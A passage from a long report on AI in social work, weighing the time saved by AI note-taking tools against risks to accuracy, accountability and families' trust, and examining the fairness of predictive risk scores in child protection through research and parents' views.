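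Supporters hope that social workers will spend the time these tools save with families. Research in Practice, which wrote its report for England's National Workload Action Group, doubts they will. It cites a British Association of Social Workers survey of 350 social workers, who worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children and carers. Since most already work beyond their contracted hours, the most likely result is a shorter working week. This fits the figures from Dumfries and Galloway, where children's social workers were working about nine hours a week more than the council paid them for before the tool arrived. A worker who saved nine hours could stop doing unpaid overtime without spending more time with families.

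That would still be a benefit. Bruff described people who were finishing work at five o'clock for the first time in years, and a profession that loses fewer experienced staff may serve families better. But councils can also use the time saved to increase caseloads. One authority had bought a tool to reduce its backlog, and its social workers told the institute that they were getting through many more cases but working the same long hours and having conversations as poor as before.

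The Workload Action Group report draws on 18 interviews, two focus groups and several discussions. Participants included officials, developers and private providers, but no children or families. The report's most useful observation is that staff spend less time writing records but more time checking them, so a council that counts only the minutes saved on typing will overestimate the gain.

Social workers seem to like the tools mainly for clerical help. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* describes a spring 2025 survey for the profession's regulator. In the survey, 83% of respondents thought AI could reduce administration, but only 48% were positive about its ability to aid decisions and 46% about its ability to identify risk and need. The survey had 203 respondents, 155 of them social workers, so it is at best a rough guide to opinion.

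### Shorter assessments in Swindon

The largest time savings in official figures come from an adult social care pilot at Swindon Borough Council. In a November 2026 press release, the Department of Health and Social Care reported that an AI tool had cut administrative time by 63%. The average time to write up a Care Act assessment fell from four hours to 90 minutes, and the time spent on the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30.

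A fall from four hours to one and a half is 62.5%, so the 63% may be the write-up figure with a different label. The department did not report the number of assessments, any comparison group or how the times were measured. Staff may have tried the tool on simpler cases, or estimated the old times from memory.

The shorter conversation needs more explanation than the shorter write-up, because an assessment conversation is already time with the person, and the department presents the pilot as a way to give staff more time for caring. Some of the lost hour was probably note-taking. Morgan said that some people estimate that manual recording takes 30% to 40% of the time in complex meetings. If writing took 40% of a 90-minute conversation, 54 minutes of talk remained, which is still 24 minutes more than a 30-minute conversation allows.

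Whether those 24 minutes matter depends on what people used to say in them. A frail person may be glad of a shorter visit, and a social worker who isn't typing may ask better questions. But people often take a while to bring up difficult things. The woman with arthritis in the earlier example got a smaller budget because she played down her bad days. She might have mentioned them only after half an hour, when the social worker asked to see the bathroom. Ferguson's social worker talked with John's family for 40 minutes after the mood had improved, longer than an average Swindon assessment.

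Even a good transcript of a 30-minute conversation cannot include what the person would have said if it had gone on longer. If the council measures only time, it will count a shorter conversation as more efficient even when it misses a need. To check for missed needs, the council could compare the care that people received before and after the change, and count how many soon needed another assessment.

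### Talking in front of a phone

The worry that families say less when recorded is hard to test, because researchers do not know what people would otherwise have said. Bruff and Morgan both reported few refusals. Morgan's staff explain the tool, offer to switch it off at any point, and use pen and paper when someone objects. The refusals have come from parents and carers. Morgan suspects children go along with recording because of the imbalance of power, so their agreement is weak evidence that they speak freely.

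Some of the institute's interviewees described children who disliked the device because of bad experiences with recorded police interviews. Others would not use it with adults who have paranoia or schizophrenia. They also said that discussing consent could feel pointless in a crisis. The safety or care of people with the most reason to fear a recording often depends on what they disclose.

Many social workers, however, told the institute that they were more present in a conversation when they did not have to look at a laptop. A notebook can also put people off, and they may draw conclusions from when a social worker writes and when she does not. One social worker used the time she saved to message children about ordinary things, such as their day at school. The tools may make some families more guarded and others more talkative, and an average could hide both effects.

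Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) point out in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* that research has concentrated on staff. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the CELCIS webinar about an experiment with carers in England, recruited through an online panel. Each carer read one of three versions of an assessment of someone's care needs. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool took them and the social worker checked the summary. In the third, an AI tool took them and no check was mentioned.

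The carers rated the process lower on almost every measure without the social worker's check. With the check, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person would give enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating people as more than a case. The carers were judging an imagined assessment, so the experiment shows what they considered fair, and only indirectly what they would have told a social worker. It also suggests that public support depends on the social worker's check, which sometimes takes two minutes in practice.

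### Whether writing up is part of thinking

A social worker who writes a note has to decide what mattered on the visit, what follows from it and whether she can defend it. If software writes the first draft, she may accept its ranking of what mattered without forming her own. The draft about the uncle reads smoothly, and she could approve it without asking why the mother paused.

Research in Practice lists deskilling and over-reliance among the risks, especially for newly qualified staff, and lower "cognitive load", or mental effort, among the benefits. These may all reflect the same reduction in effort, which is welcome when a social worker is typing up who attended a meeting but worrying when she is deciding whether a child is safe.

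However, much of the writing that the tools replace, such as pasted paragraphs and entries about voicemails, takes little thought. In the survey of 350 social workers, 32% spent no time on reflective practice in a week and another 42% spent less than an hour. Some of them might think a case through better by discussing it with a colleague for an hour than by spending an evening writing it up. Editing can also involve thought. Morgan said that social workers may at first have to rewrite drafts completely, and he was content for this to take as long as writing the records themselves.

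It would make sense for the tool to draft the account of what people said and for the social worker to write the analysis from scratch. That would save less time than Swindon reported. A researcher could test the value of this approach by showing social workers the same recorded visit, randomly assigning them to write the analysis or edit a draft, and asking them a week later what worried them about the case. Studies of these tools have mostly asked users how they feel about them, but users could find the work easier whether or not editing a draft weakens their grasp of the case.

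### Notes written by one system and read by another

Drafted notes matter more once other software relies on them. Research in Practice describes a search tool in North Yorkshire that indexes everything in the case system and answers questions in ordinary language. The tool cut the time to find a safety plan from about three minutes to ten seconds. Other tools can produce a chronology, a report or a care plan from the file.

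Suppose a new social worker asks such a tool whether there are concerns about the boy's relatives. Its answer, taken from the earlier note, is that his mother described a positive relationship with the uncle. The social worker puts this in a report for a review meeting, and a later summary draws on both the note and the report. Two documents now appear to support the claim, but both are based on one hedged sentence in a transcript that the supplier has deleted.

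Rare errors can also add up. Nobody has measured how often serious errors remain after notes are checked, but if one note in a hundred still contained one, and the errors were independent, a file of 80 notes would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 - 0.99⁸⁰). Someone who reads the whole file may notice that a mistaken sentence about suicidal thinking doesn't fit the text around it, but a summary may highlight the sentence because it is alarming.

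Errors from a shared tool are also less likely to cancel out than individual social workers' quirks, because they appear in the notes of everyone who uses it. A model trained on Gemma's summaries could predict that women need less help than men with the same conditions, and more data would only increase its confidence in that prediction.

Drafting tools may also remove signals that earlier software could use. In the Behavioural Insights Team's 2017 project, the most useful signal that a case would return was the careful way social workers justified closing it. A tool that writes every closure in the same confident style would erase that signal, even if every fact in the note were correct. More consistent notes, which supporters of the tools consider an improvement, would contain less information in this respect.

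Still, a later reader may gain more than she loses. Morgan can ask the tool for exactly what someone said on a subject and put those words in the record, which few people could do from handwritten notes. A child's own sentence is better evidence than a social worker's paraphrase, and an adult who asks for the file 20 years later may value it more. Someone has to add the quotation to the record and check it before the transcript disappears. Bruff also wants decision makers to be able to identify the use of AI more easily, so that a judge can ask whoever wrote a note how they checked it. Labels would help less with a report that a person wrote from an AI summary of other people's notes.

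### Who answers for the note

In practice, social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce. This fits their professional duty to keep accurate records, and many accept it willingly. But a social worker cannot test the model for bias, choose the supplier or set the time allowed for checking. Bruff said it is unclear how far the blame should extend beyond the social worker, to the council and the companies that built the software, if a false statement reaches a court.

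The Department for Education calls the national guidance of 20 November 2026 "foundational" and expects to add further resources. The guidance, which comes with a quick guide for practitioners, is aimed mainly at local authorities, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care. The Department of Health and Social Care says these principles cover governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, welcomed the guidance for keeping practitioners' judgement central and said that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. That moves some of the burden away from individual practitioners, but the guidance is non-statutory, so it cannot require councils to give staff time to check drafts.

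Social Work England reports broad agreement among its survey respondents and in the literature that social workers should answer for the accuracy of their records. It expects employers to buy tools responsibly and to develop effective ways of checking the tools' output. Its researchers advised it to consider whether its professional standards need updating. In its survey, 86% of social workers who had graduated in the past five years had received no specific preparation for using AI. Of all the social workers surveyed, 24% had used generative AI without direction from their employer, and focus group participants knew of personal information being entered into public chatbots.

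The CQC, England's care regulator, also warns in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that staff may lack the training to check outputs and that liability can be unclear. After discussions in summer 2026, the Social Care Institute for Excellence reported in *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care* (2026) that councils were often working on the same problems in parallel. It wanted their use of AI to be transparent and grounded in professional judgement, but did not advise them to avoid it.

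The Ada Lovelace Institute asked regulators and councils to agree on when the tools are suitable for statutory work, such as child protection enquiries. Some councils ban them for this work, while others encourage them. In September 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, ten regulators and 28 accredited registers announced plans for shared principles on professionals' use of AI in the *Joint Statement of Intent*. Agreement would help most at meetings between agencies. Some police forces prohibit the tools when their officers meet social workers and children, and health services have their own rules about which products staff may use. A social worker with council-approved software may therefore still have to take notes by hand.

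## Whether an accurate score can still wrong the person scored

Vaithianathan told the CELCIS webinar on predictive tools that a mother's own removal as a child is the kind of fact her models use. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (Keddell, 2019) cites a New Zealand study in which a parent's contact with child protection was the third most predictive input. If a woman who spent part of her childhood in foster care now has a baby, the entry in her file may be correct and may help predict what happens to the baby. But she was a child at the time and did nothing to cause it, so she could reasonably feel wronged if an agency counted it against her as a mother.

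Her complaint is the moral one among those practitioners make when they call these systems reductive. Fuller records and better software would not resolve it.

### The argument and its premises

The scored person's objection has two premises. A public body owes her a decision that considers her own circumstances, and an agency that decides by score treats her as one of a group of people with similar records. If both are true, deciding by score fails her even when the score is accurate. Emily Keddell, who researches social work at the University of Otago in New Zealand, argues along these lines. She regards child protection as a law-like process, and due process in law depends on considering each person individually. Much of her article concerns faulty data, but this argument would still hold if the data were corrected.

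The premise about groups is largely correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls with identical records, every family got the same score. More inputs would make the group smaller. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million different records, so few families will match exactly on Allegheny's 126 inputs. When a family matches no one, there are no identical past cases to base its score on, so the model uses weights learned from tens of thousands of other records. The prediction about the woman therefore depends on what happened to other people, however detailed her record is.

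Social workers also rely on other people's cases when they judge a family. A social worker who worries because a mother won't open the door is drawing on her experience of other mothers, or on what colleagues have taught her about them. Keddell accepts that people also sort families into categories, and that a social worker can learn skewed lessons from an unusual set of cases. If generalising from other people's cases wrongs a family, then experienced social workers wrong families on every visit, because learning from the job means generalising from earlier cases.

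The premise about what a public body owes people should therefore be narrowed. A mother can reasonably demand that whoever decides her case listen to facts that make a generalisation wrong about her, though not that the decision avoid generalisation altogether. Suppose her file shows three calls about her child, all from the father, who is fighting her for custody. A model that counts calls will raise her score whatever his motive was. A social worker who hears about the dispute can discount the calls, but one who refuses to hear about it fails her as badly as a manager who acts on the score alone.

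How fully an agency should listen to a parent depends on what it is about to do. A council can send her a leaflet about a playgroup without interviewing her, but it must give her a very full hearing before taking her child away. Investigation is harder to place because it is how an agency learns about a family's circumstances, so a hotline cannot consider them fully beforehand. But an investigation can be a serious intrusion. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) quotes one American mother who said that officials had stripped her child naked and gone through her cabinets.

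### Experiments on feeling reduced to a number

Researchers can measure whether people feel reduced by a score. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a small British city. Each participant thought aloud about 15 invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, frozen a bank account, or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight. One said that a decision was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored the man's actual ability. Another was content for a lender to turn down an applicant who already had debts, because he had shown that he could not repay them.

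The second participant seems to have distinguished between judging people by their own conduct and judging them by other people's. The two overlap, since existing debts predict default only because other borrowers with debts have defaulted. But the distinction fits what Binns and colleagues found when 65 people online compared four explanations of the same decision. These participants tended to give the lowest fairness ratings to an explanation that described a similar past customer, and higher ratings to one that described what the applicant would have to change. When another 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, or none, the kind made little difference. No case had a human decision maker, so the study does not show that a computer makes people feel more reduced than a bank manager would.

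In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon compared human and algorithmic decisions about staff in five experiments. In the first, 199 people recruited online read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Some read that managers had chosen the workers, and others that an algorithm had. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 and the second at 4.21. Participants thought the algorithm had considered more factors than the managers, about seven against six, but had given less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude. If an agency's algorithm is criticised as reductive, adding inputs may therefore not persuade its critics.

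The effect was much smaller among people with more at stake. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a private university about a new system for deciding on pay, promotions and layoffs. Those who read about a human resources team rated it 3.52, and those who read about an algorithm rated it 3.35. The gap was 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 in the first experiment. This means that a random person from the human resources group would give a higher rating than a random person from the algorithm group about 53% of the time, compared with 64% in the first experiment. Whether the process emphasised numbers, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as potential for growth, mattered slightly more than whether a human or an algorithm decided. Employees gave lower ratings to processes that relied on numbers, even when human teams ran them.

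A third experiment, with 189 people, varied how much control humans had over staff bonuses. Participants thought it fairer for people to decide with the option of consulting an algorithm than for an algorithm to decide and people to adjust its answer by up to 10%. If this holds in social work, families might more readily accept Larimer County's arrangement, in which a team discusses the call before looking at a score, than Allegheny's, which defaults to an investigation but allows an override.

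Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, and also found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings for justice, fairness and trust. But in an online experiment with 929 people that Pfeuffer reports, a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether participants thought an AI system was fair.

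### From job applicants to families

All these experiments measure perceptions, and people can feel reduced by a fair process or well treated by an unfair one. The findings also may not carry over to social work. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who can apply elsewhere, a parent can't choose another child protection agency. A child protection decision also concerns a child, whose interests may conflict with the parent's. Most participants judged an imagined case, and most of the decisions in the studies were final, whereas a risk score usually starts an inquiry.

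A family's circumstances are harder to count than an employee's hours, so the feeling that a score misses what matters could be stronger in child welfare than in the workplace experiments. But those experiments compared algorithms with managers whom participants had no particular reason to distrust. In the American workshops, 26 participants did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. People who distrust the agencies may not prefer a human decision.

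The closest match to social care is a German experiment on public services. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people about three decisions, including one on a mother's application for a daycare place for her three-year-old. Some participants learned only the outcome. Others also read that the authority had followed the regulations, saw the general criteria, or saw how the criteria applied to the case. Overall, participants thought automated decisions were less fair than human ones, but giving reasons specific to the case closed most of that gap.

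Reasons specific to the case may make an algorithm's decision seem fairer where general information does not. In the last of Newman and colleagues' experiments, 213 students expected to record a job interview on video. A description of what the assessor would look for made a human assessor seem fairer, but not an algorithm. This experiment and the German study differ in too many ways to settle the point, but an agency that publishes a list of its model's inputs should not expect it to reassure a parent. In the German study, the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, so the result shows only that people like a specific explanation. An agency could produce a persuasive one that had little to do with how its model reached the score.

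### What parents say

Stapleton and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people, including many child welfare workers and 14 parents with experience of the system. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and an organisation for affected parents, which probably attracted critics, and they conclude that agencies should not use these models at all. The workshops therefore give good evidence of why parents object to the models, but not of how many do.

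Several parents complained about being judged by other people's lives. One thought it unfair that her neighbours' cases should count against her, and another objected to the use of "somebody else's history". A mother who had gone on welfare after her partner left said, "Basically to survive, I get a stigma." Another parent worried that a model would leave out what families were already doing to keep a child safe. Ten participants wanted postcodes and demographic details kept out. An agency could often exclude them without losing much average accuracy, as the ACLU's test with juvenile probation records suggests, but racial disparities would then be harder to correct if the developers needed data on race to do so.

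Only one participant had been in foster care and one was an adoptee, so the workshops show little about how people who grew up in care see their records. The former foster child, who had since worked in the system for 31 years, said that if a family has had six cases, the agency has failed to help six times, and the number is "measuring the system". A risk model would treat the same number as a sign of risk in the family. Three participants feared that models would be biased against people who had been in care themselves, like the mother at the start of this section. The written account also matters to adults who ask for their files, because a folder of scores would give them much less to recognise or dispute.

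Parents did not think people in the system treated them as individuals either. One said agencies already looked at a parent's age and postcode without data analytics. Participants also suggested using data to help parents disprove false claims that agencies had made about them, which would be unnecessary if social workers' records were fair. A note that calls a mother hostile after one bad meeting can leave out as much about her as a score does, and colleagues may repeat it for years.

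Many of these parents asked for rules on how agencies may use the models, regular checks on the effects, and a share in the decisions. Better explanations would not have satisfied them. One administrator suggested changing "high risk" to "high need". Others said any label from a model would make them uncomfortable, because they minded more who was applying it and what would follow. The German participants, who found specific reasons reassuring, were not facing an agency that could take their children.

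### Being heard and correcting the record

Keddell's argument is strongest on these questions of procedure. She wants families to understand the decisions made about them, to take part in them and to challenge a score they think is wrong. She argues that the right to challenge and correct data matters more because agencies often link people's data without asking. She worries that officials will treat a score as objective and a parent's account as mere opinion. She also objects that prediction is only one of social work's tasks. Reducing a risk takes a relationship of trust, and a parent who learns that a computer has marked her as high risk may stop talking to social workers.

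She reports that Allegheny had declined to publish its model's weights. The county now supplies them on request, which helps researchers more than parents. A mother needs to know which entries raised her score, and she needs someone with the power to remove any that are false. Allegheny's rule that investigators never see the score protects the family from an investigator who has already made up her mind, but it also prevents the investigator from explaining why the family came to the top of the list.

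An agency may have to choose between accuracy and fairness to individuals. Some American states delete records of investigations that found no abuse, so that an unfounded allegation does not count against a family later. Child protection officials in Chicago dropped a model that rated thousands of children as almost certain to die or suffer serious injury. One later proposal for improving its predictions was to stop deleting records of unfounded allegations. Keddell opposes this. The predictions might well improve, but families whom the agency had found no reason to suspect would lose a protection. Finding out about abuse that nobody reports would require even more intrusion, because most of it happens at home. In 2010 the British government closed ContactPoint, a database meant to cover every child, partly because of objections to surveillance.

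Most of these demands apply equally to decisions made without a model. A social worker can ignore a mother's account, refuse to give reasons or leave a false allegation in the file. Keddell concedes this but thinks algorithms add to the problem because they look scientific and are hard to explain. Some models are easier to explain than others, and a weighted sum can be easier to inspect than a hunch if the family has somebody to inspect it for them. Joanna Redden, who studied 61 automated systems that governments had cancelled, told CELCIS that the communities subject to these tools have very limited opportunity to challenge them. She found that protest, press investigations and court cases often contributed to the cancellations, but these are little help to an individual parent trying to correct one wrong entry.

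### The 2020 ethics review

In January 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care published *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, which it had commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford's Rees Centre. Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) asked first whether anyone should use machine learning in this field at all, and only then how to use it well. They read the literature, held a discussion with 31 people from councils, industry, research and interest groups, and ran a workshop with ten family members who had experience of children's social care.

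Leslie and colleagues include respect for each person's dignity and "the uniqueness of their aspirations, cultures, contexts, and life plans" among their central values, but they do not conclude that a model must violate it. They think data could also help families pursue goals they set for themselves. In their view, whether it does depends partly on conditions outside the software, especially spending cuts, the readiness of organisations and the people in them, and cycles of poverty and discrimination. A council that buys a model because it can no longer afford enough social workers may have nobody free to listen to the families the model flags.

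One of Leslie and colleagues' eight recommendations is that councils should seek consent when they design, buy and introduce models. This would answer much of Keddell's complaint, but consent means little if refusing looks suspicious, and social workers do rate parents on how well they cooperate. Leslie and colleagues also recommend using data to find out why families need social care. This avoids the problem of individual treatment, because nobody has to score a particular family to learn that evictions in a district tend to come before referrals.

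### The cost of refusing a useful score

People who oppose scoring can overlook those whom a score would have helped. Putnam-Hornstein told CELCIS that the Los Angeles project began with a weekend call from the county's child welfare chief after a child had died. He was tired of discovering only after each death what his staff had missed. Supervisors there had 20 to 40 open investigations at a time, and one told her that finding a family's history used to take 41 clicks but took only one with the new tool. A child whose history nobody has time to read isn't getting individual consideration either. If the reported fall in deaths and near-deaths in Los Angeles is real, some children are alive because a score led a supervisor to look more closely.

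Parents can benefit too. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, a score that used the tick-box for fear found 28 more harmed children in 200 investigations than a random choice did, so it would also spare 28 families an investigation where no child had been harmed. In practice, an agency without a score relies on social workers' choices, not chance, so by refusing a score it gives up only the improvement the score would make on those choices.

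This argument justifies using a score to decide where to look, but not refusing to listen afterwards. A supervisor can act on an alert and still hear the mother explain that all three calls came from her former husband. The argument also depends on the score being useful, and people disagree about who should have to prove that. Redden endorses a view she attributes to Sanders and a colleague, that organisations should show that predictive analytics works and will do no harm before using it. No agency could show that it will do no harm, because every way of choosing families, including the current one, harms some of them. It would be fairer to ask for evidence that a model does better than current practice.

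### Strengths, offers of help and a family's own account

Ten workshop participants wanted models, and child welfare in general, to focus on families' strengths. Social workers can already record strengths on the North Carolina scale, but a model can only use what agencies have written down, and their databases rarely show, for example, that a grandmother has moved in to help. Keddell describes an attempt to predict which allegations investigators would not confirm, in the hope that protective factors would explain the result. The model was about as accurate as others, but the best predictors were factors such as the type of allegation and the delay before the investigation. Recording strengths would give readers a fairer picture of a family, though a model that used them would still score parents. Managers who prefer good news would also have more of it to record, so agencies should record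 strengths in addition to problems, not instead of them.

If an agency used scores only to offer help, less would be at stake for families, and the agency would owe them less individual consideration beforehand. Several participants liked the idea of using models to direct childcare, housing or money to families. Others feared that this would bring more families under surveillance, since American professionals who provide help often have a legal duty to report suspected abuse. One participant said, "people can't ask for help without a report." The offer would have to be voluntary, and nobody could hold a refusal against the family. The agency would also have to give up uses like the one in Los Angeles, where the score is used to direct attention to children already under investigation. It would need a score to ration help only if there were not enough for everyone who asked.

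Letting families add their own account comes closest to answering the remaining complaint, because they could explain why the usual pattern does not fit them. A text box would not be enough, since most of the models described here do not use text, and software that summarised a mother's statement might lose the one detail that mattered. A child, a mother and a father may also need to write separately, since one may be afraid of another. Parents who write confidently would gain most, so others would need an advocate. A council could begin with disputed entries and require a named social worker to answer each objection before the entry counted towards a score. This would use some of the staff time that many councils buy the software to save.
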